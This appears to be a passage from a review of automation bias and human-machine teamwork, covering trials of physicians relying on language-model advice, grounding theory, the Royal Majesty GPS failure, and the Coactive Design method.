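Qazi and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in a trial of behavioural nudges, posted in June 2026. A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing any options. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

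One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets at the top of the screen, to set expectations. Below that, each recommendation had an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average of confidence scores from three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to Qazi and colleagues' trial registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green at 100%.

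Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and an improvement near its lower end would be hard to notice in practice. The score mainly reflects the final diagnosis because the best diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one 9, while the next steps together earned at most 3, according to a copy of the registration on the trial database Syfrah (2026).

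We can't tell from this single average whether the physicians also rejected correct advice more often. If the score weights the six cases equally and the nudge made no difference on the three with sound advice, the gain on the three with flawed advice was 15.2 points. That would be about two-thirds of the loss that flawed advice seems to have caused in the first trial, though the cases and the model were different. If the physicians did worse on the sound cases, the gain on the flawed ones was larger. They may instead have done better on the sound cases, if a green or orange light made them more willing to accept good advice.

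The answer matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, far more than a physician should encounter in practice. If only 5% were flawed, a gain of 15.2 points on those cases would raise the average score by 0.76 points. A loss of less than one point on the cases with sound advice would cancel that gain.

The lights may also have worked better in the trial than they would in a hospital. Researchers inserted the errors into text that the model had otherwise written, and a language model may detect such insertions easily. Other language models are more likely to share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating the advice. The lights would then be least reliable for ChatGPT's own mistakes, which are the ones physicians most need to catch.

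The result also doesn't show whether the physicians checked more. They may have looked harder at the findings when they saw red, or they may have followed the light instead of the recommendation. Following the light would be an improvement if the light were usually right, but it would still be automation bias, because the physicians would be relying on a second automated cue instead of the first. Showing physicians the wrong light on a few cases would reveal how many follow it.

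### Explanations

If people follow wrong advice because they can't see the reasons for it, an explanation should help them judge it. For that to work, checking the explanation has to be easier than solving the problem alone, and the explanation for a wrong answer has to look worse than the explanation for a right one. A satnav that shows its whole route on a map meets both conditions, because a driver can see at a glance if the route goes through the wrong town. A coloured patch on an X-ray marking the area the software relied on may not meet either condition.

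The medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the same advice came with an image highlighting the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the AI, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a clue that something was wrong.

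Language models can explain their answers and cite sources that a person can look up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions both without help and with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when a physician had answered correctly without help and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4).

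That percentage is their relative self-reliance. Their relative AI reliance was almost the same, at 64.3%. The sum of the two exceeds 1 by 0.29, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad better than chance, but 0.29 is far from the perfect score of 1. The study compared the model's help only with no help, so it can't show what the citations contributed. That would have required another group that saw the same answers without citations.

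### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem when they would otherwise accept an answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which online participants changed ingredients in meals to reduce their carbohydrate content. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation.

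Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective ones. The benefit was greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably needed it least.

More recent results show that forming one's own answer first is only partial protection. The pathology experts who abandoned correct judgements had all made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who got the AI's opinion first with clinicians who got it second. According to *AI Consilium*, both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but a gain in average accuracy doesn't show how well either group resisted bad advice. A later section covers the trial's main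 subject, how to divide work between clinicians and AI.

Deciding first can also do harm, because people may keep their own wrong answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a person working alone would be right 80% of the time, whether the system is right or wrong. She would then be right in 40 of the 50 cases where the system is wrong. If deciding first raises the share of those 40 cases in which she keeps her answer from 40% to 65%, she avoids 10 more errors.

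In the 950 cases where the system is right, she would be wrong alone in 190. Suppose she normally switches to the system's answer in 80% of these, but committing to her own answer first reduces this to 70%. She then makes 19 more errors, almost twice as many as she avoids. With a system this accurate, forcing her to answer first reduces her total errors only if the rate at which she accepts correct advice falls by less than about five percentage points.

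Answering first also takes time. If each first answer took two minutes, she would spend more than 33 hours on them over the 1,000 cases. Even if she accepted correct advice as often as before, she would spend over three hours for each error avoided. That is worthwhile to prevent a missed cancer, but not a misfiled expense claim.

The balance changes when the system is wrong more often, or when its errors are much more harmful than the person's. It might also improve if she had to decide first only when a confidence display showed a low rating. The display would have to appear before the recommendation, since she can't form an independent view after reading the recommendation.

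### What organisations and the law can require

Remedies aimed at individuals do little good if their organisation prefers the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers for embezzlement because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong. Training branch staff to question the accounts would not have helped them, because they would still have had to convince the Post Office.

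Kahn and colleagues recommend setting standards of understanding that people must meet to be qualified to use a system. They want designers to follow a consistent approach that takes account of human factors, and existing users to get a clear explanation when that approach changes. They also recommend that organisations review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes.

Two US military systems show why organisations can't simply encourage more doubt. The Army ran its Patriot missile system in a way that inclined crews to follow the automation, while the Navy's practice with its AEGIS combat system favoured human judgement. Army crews caused harm by following wrong directions from the automation, and Navy crews caused harm through a bias against it. Cases like these can show how a policy contributed to an accident, but not how many accidents a different policy would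 have prevented.

After US regulators investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 to update their software. The update made alerts more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Suspension is closer to accountability than to a warning. Drivers received a written summary of the update, which they could skip, and no training. Regulators opened an investigation of the update four months later.

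Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

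The evidence from Skitka's students suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. The briefing they received covered almost exactly what Article 14 requires people to remain aware of, and it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The power to override a system also doesn't help an overseer who doesn't notice that the system is wrong. The requirement to understand the system's limits could help more if companies meet it by letting overseers practise on real failures instead of giving them a list to read.

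Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Skitka's pairs shared a screen and each could rely on the other to watch it, so their failure doesn't show that separate checks would fail. But if both people start from the match the machine proposed, they may well make the same mistake. An agency could test this by mixing false matches into the real ones and counting how many get past both checkers, and how many true matches they reject.

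## How people and machines establish common ground

Warnings, training and confidence displays leave a person to judge a machine's output as an outside observer. People who work well together also mention what the other may have missed, ask when something is unclear, and say when they are in trouble. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) asked what automation would need to support people in similar ways. Their answer builds on the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of how two people hold a conversation.

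### Clark's account of conversation

In Clark's account, saying something is not enough to communicate it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". He had spoken the whole question at the start, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until she had confirmed what it was.

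Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding because it adds what the first person said to the pair's common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

Understanding is never perfect, so people settle for enough of it to serve their current purpose. In casual talk a nod will do, but someone who reads out a book's identification number waits to hear it repeated. The medium also affects how much confirmation people seek. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If the connection is unreliable, they may send more messages before they treat the plan as settled, and one may telephone if no reply comes.

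Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood. This evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a reply that fits what they said, or the other person's continued attention. In their view, speakers who only watched for signs of misunderstanding would often assume they had been understood on little evidence.

Someone who relies on an alarm has only the weaker kind of evidence. Silence may mean that nothing is wrong, that the alarm has stopped working, or that there is a fault it can't detect. A person who doesn't distinguish between these possibilities is likely to make omission errors.

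Conversation also works because people share the effort. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how pairs of people agree on what one of them is describing. One speaker called an abstract figure "the person ice skating that has two arms?", in a questioning tone that invited the listener to accept the description or ask for a better one. Pairs repaired, expanded or replaced a description until both accepted it. A rough attempt and a quick repair can take the pair less effort than a perfect description would take the speaker. A person instructing a machine that can't help with repairs has to get the instruction right the first time.

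### From conversation to teamwork

Klein and colleagues extended Clark's ideas by studying relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football teams. They call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the other's. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms don't meet this definition, nor do two researchers who work in parallel on separate halves of a paper and then combine them.

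Many uses of decision aids are not joint activity by this definition. A radiologist may change her reading of a mammogram because of the software's marks, but nothing she sees or thinks changes the marks. A pilot and an autopilot come closer to joint activity, because each has to respond to what the other has done to the aircraft.

People in a joint activity also enter what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to do the extra work of coordination. They put aside some of their own short-term goals, try to notice and repair misunderstandings, and tell the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a two-car convoy, an example adapted from Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice knows the way and is going in the same direction, so he can follow her.

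For Bob to follow Alice in a convoy, Alice has to know that he is behind her. She then drives more slowly, doesn't weave through traffic, and avoids a shorter but more complicated route. Suppose instead that a friend arranged the convoy, and neither driver is sure what the other agreed to. When Alice turns down several side streets, Bob may decide that she is lost and leave, and she may circle back to look for him. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive home without him.

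Coordination has three requirements in this account. Interpredictability means the parties can anticipate each other's actions well enough to plan their own. Common ground lets them understand each other's signals without spelling everything out. Directability means each can deliberately change what the other is doing as conditions change. In a convoy, for example, Bob needs to predict that Alice will wait for him at a junction, they both need to know where the convoy ends, and he needs a way to make her stop, such as flashing his lights.

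Predictability also determines when silence is informative. If everyone on a team knows that whoever sees a certain problem must call it out, a colleague's silence is good evidence that the problem hasn't occurred. The inference fails if the colleague doesn't know the rule or can't see the problem.

### Common ground as a process

Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is a process of communicating, testing, updating and repairing what people believe about the situation and about each other, not a state in which everyone has the same information. Common ground needs constant work because people see different things as the situation changes and interpret them differently.

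Their opening example is a conversation between two anaesthetists during a brain operation. The senior one had left the room while the patient was stable. While he was away, the patient's heart rate fell, and the junior anaesthetist's treatment made it rise too far. The senior anaesthetist returned, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. The junior one replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", meaning slow.

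The reply made sense because of three sources of common ground. The first was the doctors' prior knowledge, including that a fast heartbeat was safer than a slow one in this operation. The second was what had happened so far, which the senior doctor caught up on by learning from the reply that the heart rate had been too low. The third was the patient's current state, which both could see on the monitors. Someone who had only the monitors would have seen a heart beating too fast and might have looked for the wrong cause.

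Teams maintain common ground through six activities. They prepare by agreeing on routines, add reminders and clarifications as they work, and update anyone who was away or busy. They also monitor each other for signs that understanding is slipping, notice anomalies that suggest it has already slipped, and repair the misunderstanding. The junior anaesthetist gave an update and repaired a misunderstanding in a few words.

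For a signal to work, its recipient has to attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it, and act on it. Klein and colleagues take these four steps from Clark, who called them the joint action ladder. A later step is good evidence of the earlier ones, since someone who answers an email sensibly has almost certainly read it. Inferring a later step from an earlier one is risky, because an email that has arrived may still be unread.

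To get anything done, people often have to risk assuming that others know what they need to know, which can lead to what Klein and colleagues call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Suppose a manager wrongly assumes that an employee knows something. The employee doesn't realize he should know it, so he doesn't ask. The manager takes the lack of questions as confirmation that he knows. She then interprets everything he does based on this mistaken belief, until something happens that makes no sense to her.

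Even a direct question may not prevent a breakdown in common ground. In a flight simulation, researchers simulated a leak in one wing's fuel tank, but the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make that wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling poorly, but he could keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

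### Where communication failed on the Royal Majesty

On the Royal Majesty, communication failed at each of the four steps, and some of the failures were between people.

| Signal | Recipient | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The GPS receiver's chirp and the letters SOL and DR | Watch officers | Attending |
| The "invalid" mark in the receiver's data | Autopilot | Perceiving |
| The chief officer's report that the ship had passed the buoy | Master | Understanding |
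| The lookouts' reports of lights and of blue and white water | Second officer | Understanding or acting |

The watch officers testified to the NTSB that they had not seen the letters SOL and DR during their watches, although they knew what the letters meant. More training in reading the display would therefore not have helped much.

Their experience had also given them reason to expect that a GPS fault would be obvious. When the satellite signal was poor on earlier voyages, the map on the radar display had jumped about, which the crew called "chopping", and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded too. Nothing in their testimony suggested that this happened on the voyage from Bermuda. They had learned to treat a steady map and a silent alarm as evidence of a good signal, but the equipment behaved the same way when the receiver had no signal at all.

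The makers of the two devices had a similar misunderstanding. Raytheon, which made the receiver, used a mark in the data to show that a position was invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a satellite position to send empty fields or stop transmitting, for example, but not to send dead-reckoned positions. While the ship was under construction, STN Atlas was told that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but not that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning, so it had no reason to ask about that mode.

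The master asked the chief officer three times about the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. The third time, the chief officer said the ship had passed it and confirmed that he had detected it on radar. He didn't mention that he had been unable to see it, and the master didn't ask. The master later cited his officers' reports of the buoys as one reason he hadn't verified the ship's position himself.

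The four steps also suggest how the navigation system should have warned the officers. To get their attention, it needed an alarm on the bridge that lasted longer than a second. To perceive the message, they needed a display they could read from where they stood. To understand it, they needed to be told that the position was now an estimate that ignored wind and current, and how far off it might be. The ship drifted about 17 miles in roughly 33 hours, or half a mile an hour, so the radar map could have shown a circle of uncertainty growing at about that rate.

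The alarm could have pushed the officers to act by continuing until one of them entered a position from another source, such as Loran-C. The entry would have given the system evidence that the officer had acted on the problem, whereas pressing a button shows only that he wanted the noise to stop.

Officers might have hated such an alarm, because chopping had been a regular nuisance. But chopping generally lasted only a few minutes, so an alarm set to sound after the receiver had gone ten minutes without a signal would not have gone off in most of these episodes. At half a mile an hour, the ship would have drifted less than a tenth of a mile before the alarm sounded.

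### Ten challenges for automation

In 2004, this theory of teamwork led to a list of ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The challenges address four kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | What the machine would have to do |
|---|---|
| The machine stops doing its job or changes what it is doing, and nobody notices | Keep a Basic Compact; be predictable; reveal its status and intentions |
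| The machine responds to the wrong idea of what the person is doing or wants | Model people's intentions and actions; interpret their signals |
| The machine carries on with a plan that no longer fits | Be directable; negotiate goals; support planning as a collaboration |
| Coordinating with the machine distracts people or takes too much effort | Help manage attention; help control the costs of coordination |

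Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which a flight computer changed what it was doing without making this clear to the pilots. After the pilots had programmed altitude limits for their approach, air traffic control assigned them a different runway. The limits still applied, but the computer deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. A human copilot would have known that the limits still applied.

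Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what the computer had done, 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, and two recovered in time.

An autopilot can also hide a problem by dealing with it. If ice builds up on the wings, the autopilot may compensate more and more without any visible sign, until it reaches its limit. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to fly. A human pilot would have mentioned the unusual effort needed to keep the aircraft level.

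The usual remedy is an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but as with any warning, setting it to miss fewer problems produces more false alarms. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with signals that pilots could feel, which kept them aware of the automation's activity without interrupting their other work. The timing of an interruption also matters. At NASA's mission control in Houston, controllers listened to a colleague's radio channel to judge how busy that colleague was before interrupting.

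Grounding takes time even when it works. Klein and colleagues estimate that requesting a receipt for an email takes each person five or ten seconds. At 100 emails a day, that adds up to between 8 and 17 minutes per person. A receipt also shows only that the recipient has opened the message, so the later steps in grounding remain uncertain.

Some of the ten challenges conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. For example, if a satnav learned to avoid roads a driver dislikes, she would no longer know whether an unexpected turn was due to a traffic jam or a guess about her preferences.

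### Which steps of automation bias this could interrupt

Klein and colleagues drew on incidents, observations and analogies, and did not test whether better common ground reduces automation bias. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* restated their three requirements in 2014 and called for further studies of decision aids in teams of people and machines. The following argument is therefore an inference from the theory.

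Common ground could most directly prevent omission errors. If a machine clearly signals that it has stopped working properly, people don't have to watch it to find out. But the machine has to detect the failure first, as the Royal Majesty's receiver did when it lost the satellites. A diagnostic aid that reaches a wrong conclusion from good data may not detect any failure.

People might also watch less closely once they expect the machine to report its failures. Let *w* be the share of failures that a watchful person catches without such reports, and *r* the share that the machine reports. In the worst case, the person stops watching altogether and catches only the reported failures. The reports still reduce the number of missed failures if

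*r* > *w*.

Suppose a machine fails ten times a year and its operator catches five of the failures by watching. If she stops watching and relies on the machine to report its failures, she misses two instead of five when it reports eight, but six when it reports only four.

Positive evidence could also slow the growth of unwarranted trust among people who count unchecked outputs as correct. A display that showed when the machine had last compared its output with an independent source would help them tell confirmed outputs from unchecked ones. The comparison would have to be truly independent, unlike the one the Royal Majesty's autopilot made.

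Grounding might also help people who look without seeing, such as the Berlin students who remembered a low nitrogen flow as normal. The aid could have required them to enter whether the flow was normal, high or low before accepting the diagnosis. It could then have pointed out that an entry of "low" contradicted the diagnosis, while an entry of "normal" would have revealed a misreading. Each entry would take a few seconds, however, and students might learn to enter whatever the diagnosis implied.

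Common ground helps less when someone knows that the evidence contradicts the machine and follows the machine anyway. Knowing what the AI based its estimate on might have helped the pathologists who abandoned correct judgements, but explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive.

### Can a machine enter a Basic Compact?

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact that people make. They imagined that future systems might, at best, take part as a young child does, interpreting words literally, missing nuance and anticipating poorly. The person would have to make up for these weaknesses.

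William Clancey makes a stronger objection, which Klein and colleagues report with some sympathy. He argues that true collaboration requires having projects of one's own, and that machines have only tasks, so "assistant" is a better word than "teammate". Klein and colleagues keep the language of teamwork because they think it helps designers avoid unpleasant surprises, but that practical benefit wouldn't show that Clancey is wrong.

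In one of their examples, which is now dated, travel websites could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows. A language model can now ask her which roads and landmarks she recognises. But the compact also requires the parties to accept shared goals, notice when a partner has misunderstood, and warn each other before dropping out.

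These obligations differ greatly in what they require. A simple circuit that detects a failure can report it without understanding anything. Noticing a partner's confusion requires some model of what the partner believes. Only something that has goals can set them aside for the group, and Clancey's objection is strongest for this last obligation.

Klein and colleagues use the convoy example to show how hard it is to arrange a compact through an intermediary. A compact with a machine is always arranged through its designers, who decide in advance what it will signal and seldom meet its users. The officers of the Royal Majesty had never agreed with anyone at Raytheon or STN Atlas on what would happen when the GPS lost its signal. It therefore makes sense to treat the machine's side of the compact as obligations on the companies that design and install it. Others can test whether those obligations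 are met by making the machine fail and seeing what its users notice.

People can easily expect too much of a machine that keeps part of the compact. If it answers politely, repeats their instructions and asks sensible questions, they may assume it will also warn them when it can't handle a task.

### How often language models check understanding

Researchers can count how often language models produce clarifying questions or confirmations of understanding. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat, where people used OpenAI's models, with conversations from MultiWOZ, where a person played the assistant. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label each turn and compared a sample of its labels with their own.

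| | Conversations with a language model | Conversations with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants' turns that give more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |
| Users' follow-ups for each follow-up by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues state in their summary that the models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. The human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so these figures don't show that a person in the models' role would have asked more often.

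The language models may still have needed to ask questions more often than the human assistants did. Users corrected or restated earlier instructions in about 23% of their turns with the models, compared with about 7% with human assistants. But Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult. The people talking to human assistants may have had clearer tasks.

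The other differences are larger. The models seldom followed up to learn more about what the user needed, and often gave long answers that covered several possibilities. Such an answer can save the user a question, but it gives them more text to check.

Shaikh and colleagues also found that the models overused acknowledgements, such as "I understand" or a restatement of the request, and warned that these give a false sense of understanding. Clark and Brennan count acknowledgements as positive evidence of understanding, because a listener who says "uh huh" passes up a chance to say that something is unclear. A language model that produces the same words almost by default gives the user much weaker evidence.

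Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn would be a correction, restatement or restart rose from 12% at the start to 30% when the previous turn had also been one of these. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An early misunderstanding may make later ones more likely, or difficult requests may cause misunderstandings throughout a conversation.

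To test when models should ask, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 requests taken from WildChat. One request is only "I need to remove a heart", which could concern a drawing, a social media post or an operation, so the right response is to ask for clarification. Other requests call for a follow-up question, and some, such as a request to convert a line of code, call for neither.

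The tested models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23%. They responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the others. The four categories of request are about the same size, and two of them call for clarification, so a model that asked for clarification every time would score about 50%. A model that never asked anything would score about 25%, and the tested models behaved almost exactly like that.

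Shaikh and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict which requests would lead to trouble, and used its predictions to decide when to add an instruction to clarify or follow up. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to 54%. That is a large improvement, but asking for clarification every time worked almost as well. The overall score doesn't measure how many needless questions the model asked, which would matter most to someone using it all day.

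The benchmark also depends on predictions of how WildChat users would react to the answers they got. The forecasting model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but Shaikh and colleagues kept only requests it had predicted correctly, and chose those with the most confident predictions. They also classed "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, but some people who ask that would rather have a list of common causes than a question about their symptoms. The results are weak evidence about newer models, which developers may have trained to ask clarifying questions more often.

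These measurements do not show whether people make better judgements when a model asks more questions. Shaikh and colleagues cite work by Park and Kulkarni (2023) in which grounding initiated by an AI encouraged people to reflect on language models' output. Reflection might help people catch mistakes, but to show this, an experiment would also have to measure their decisions.

Clarifying questions may have mixed results, since they help the model understand the user, while automation bias is the user's failure to check the model. Understanding can improve while checking gets worse, because people easily notice when an answer misses what they meant but often can't tell when it is factually wrong.

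Suppose a model misunderstands 10 requests out of 100 and makes factual errors in another 5. The user notices 9 of the misunderstandings without trying. She checks the facts in 40% of the answers, so on average she misses 3 factual errors and 1 misunderstanding, or 4 mistakes in total. Now suppose clarifying questions prevent 8 of the misunderstandings. If she still checks 40% of the answers, she misses about 3.2 mistakes. But if the model now seems so competent that she checks only 10%, she misses 4.5 factual errors and 0.2 misunderstandings, or 4.7 mistakes in total.

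Someone who switched to a model that asks clarifying questions would save the time she used to spend correcting misunderstandings, but she would miss more wrong answers. An experimenter could test this by planting the same factual errors in the answers of two versions of a model, one that asks clarifying questions and one that doesn't, and counting how many errors people catch with each.

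## Designing work that people and machines share

Clarifying questions help a machine understand a person, but the person learns little from them about whether the machine's answers are right. She can learn more by doing some of the work alongside it. A clinician who has software read scans and write the reports may learn of a missed tumour only when the patient returns with symptoms. If she also searches the scans herself, she can look into every case where she and the software disagree.

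As a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less likely to know what is going on and be able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. It makes handing over the whole task riskier in one respect.

### What shared work reveals

Suppose a batch of scans contains 50 tumours, though nobody knows the number, and the software finds 45 of them. From its reports alone, the clinician can't tell whether it found all the tumours or only half. Now suppose she searches the scans herself and finds 40 tumours, 36 of which the software also found. She can then estimate that the software catches 36/40, or 90%, of tumours and that the batch contains about 45/0.9 = 50.

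Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that later tests confirm which findings are tumours, and that the clinician's misses are unrelated to the software's. If both tend to miss faint tumours, she will overestimate the software. If she sees the software's marks before she searches, she can learn very little from the overlap between its findings and hers.

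Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and robots, argue that people use interdependence to assess whether a machine is trustworthy. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties use to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the work can't succeed unless they are met. For example, a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are "soft", meaning help is optional but useful, as when one person tells another that it has started to rain.

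In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, Verhagen ranks working relationships between people and machines from complete independence to required interdependence. These relationships affect trust because they affect how much each party relies on the other.

However, depending on a machine doesn't always give people evidence about how reliable it is. The officers of the Royal Majesty couldn't detect the GPS fault from their hourly plots, because the plotted positions came from the GPS. Shared work helps people judge a machine only if they contribute something that didn't come from the machine.

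### Coactive Design, step by step

Coactive Design is a method for deciding which dependencies a system should support and what it needs to support them. Designers break the task into subtasks and list what each one requires, such as knowledge, skill, sensing or time. They then list who could perform each subtask and who could support the performer. Finally, they rate performers and supporters with colours, which mean different things for the two roles.

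| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help if the performer is to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Here is a small invented example for a clinician and an aid that reads lung scans.

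| Subtask | Aid performs | Clinician supports | Clinician performs | Aid supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line up the scan with last year's | Green | Red | Yellow | Yellow |
| Find suspicious spots | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Judge a spot in light of the patient's history | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Decide whether to do a biopsy | Red | Red | Green | Green |

The aid can line up the scans without help, so the designers can leave that task to it. It can't judge a spot properly without the patient's history, so the clinician has to supply that history if the aid is to assess spots. The biopsy decision belongs to the clinician, though the aid could save her time by looking up the guidelines.

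Finding spots involves a soft dependency. The clinician or the aid could do it alone, but each would miss some spots that the other would catch. A designer who only wanted to fill gaps in the aid's abilities might overlook this subtask, even though it would give the clinician the most evidence about the aid.

The designers now work out what each chosen relationship requires in observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. The other two also appear in Klein and colleagues' account of teamwork. Predictability means that each party can anticipate the other's actions, and directability means that each can influence those actions, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

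| Relationship | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and aid both search for spots | The aid's marks, and any area it couldn't read | The marks appear only after the clinician has saved her own | She can reject a mark or have the aid search an area again |
| Clinician supplies the history | Which facts about the patient the aid has used | The aid always asks when a fact it needs is missing | Her correction changes the aid's assessment |

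Holding back the marks is a form of cognitive forcing. Here it also keeps the two searches separate, so their overlap can show how much the aid misses.

Johnson and colleagues derive similar requirements from a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. To help, a person had to see the obstacle, and their answer had to affect where the robot went. Fong had the robot send the person a picture with a yes-or-no question whenever it was uncertain. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

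The aim is to give people enough information to support the relationships the designers have chosen, since too much can be as harmful as too little.

The method's last step is to check how each design choice affects the rest of the work, because a solution can create new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog to help her navigate also needs a way to tell it where to go. Similarly, a hospital might show the aid's marks from the start to save time. The table would still list both the clinician and the aid as searchers, but the clinician might now look mainly at the places the aid had marked.

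The accuracy of the ratings also depends on the designers' knowledge. If designers wrongly rate an aid as completely reliable, they may remove the check that would have exposed their mistake. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* extends the table with factors that affect whether a team member is trustworthy in a particular context, such as competence, willingness and outside conditions. That could prompt designers to ask whether an aid that reads clear scans well also reads blurred ones well, but they would still need test results to answer.

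### A robot that needed help

Johnson's team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap.

The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it, but this failed repeatedly. The robot didn't always place its hand correctly and couldn't detect whether it had hold of the hose, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check. Letting the operator preview each step made the problems visible, but a failed step still meant starting again. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

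The operator used an average of ten such scripts in each of the five hose runs, and only half of the scripts ran without intervention. Even with help, 8 of the 50 failed, but the operator recovered from all eight by trying again or using another approach. If failures at that rate were independent, about 83% of ten-script runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.84<sup>10</sup>), so a robot that could not recover would have failed most of its runs, even with someone correcting its movements.

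Keeping older ways of working available also helped. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% required control of individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues report that they would have failed three of the five runs without joint-by-joint control.

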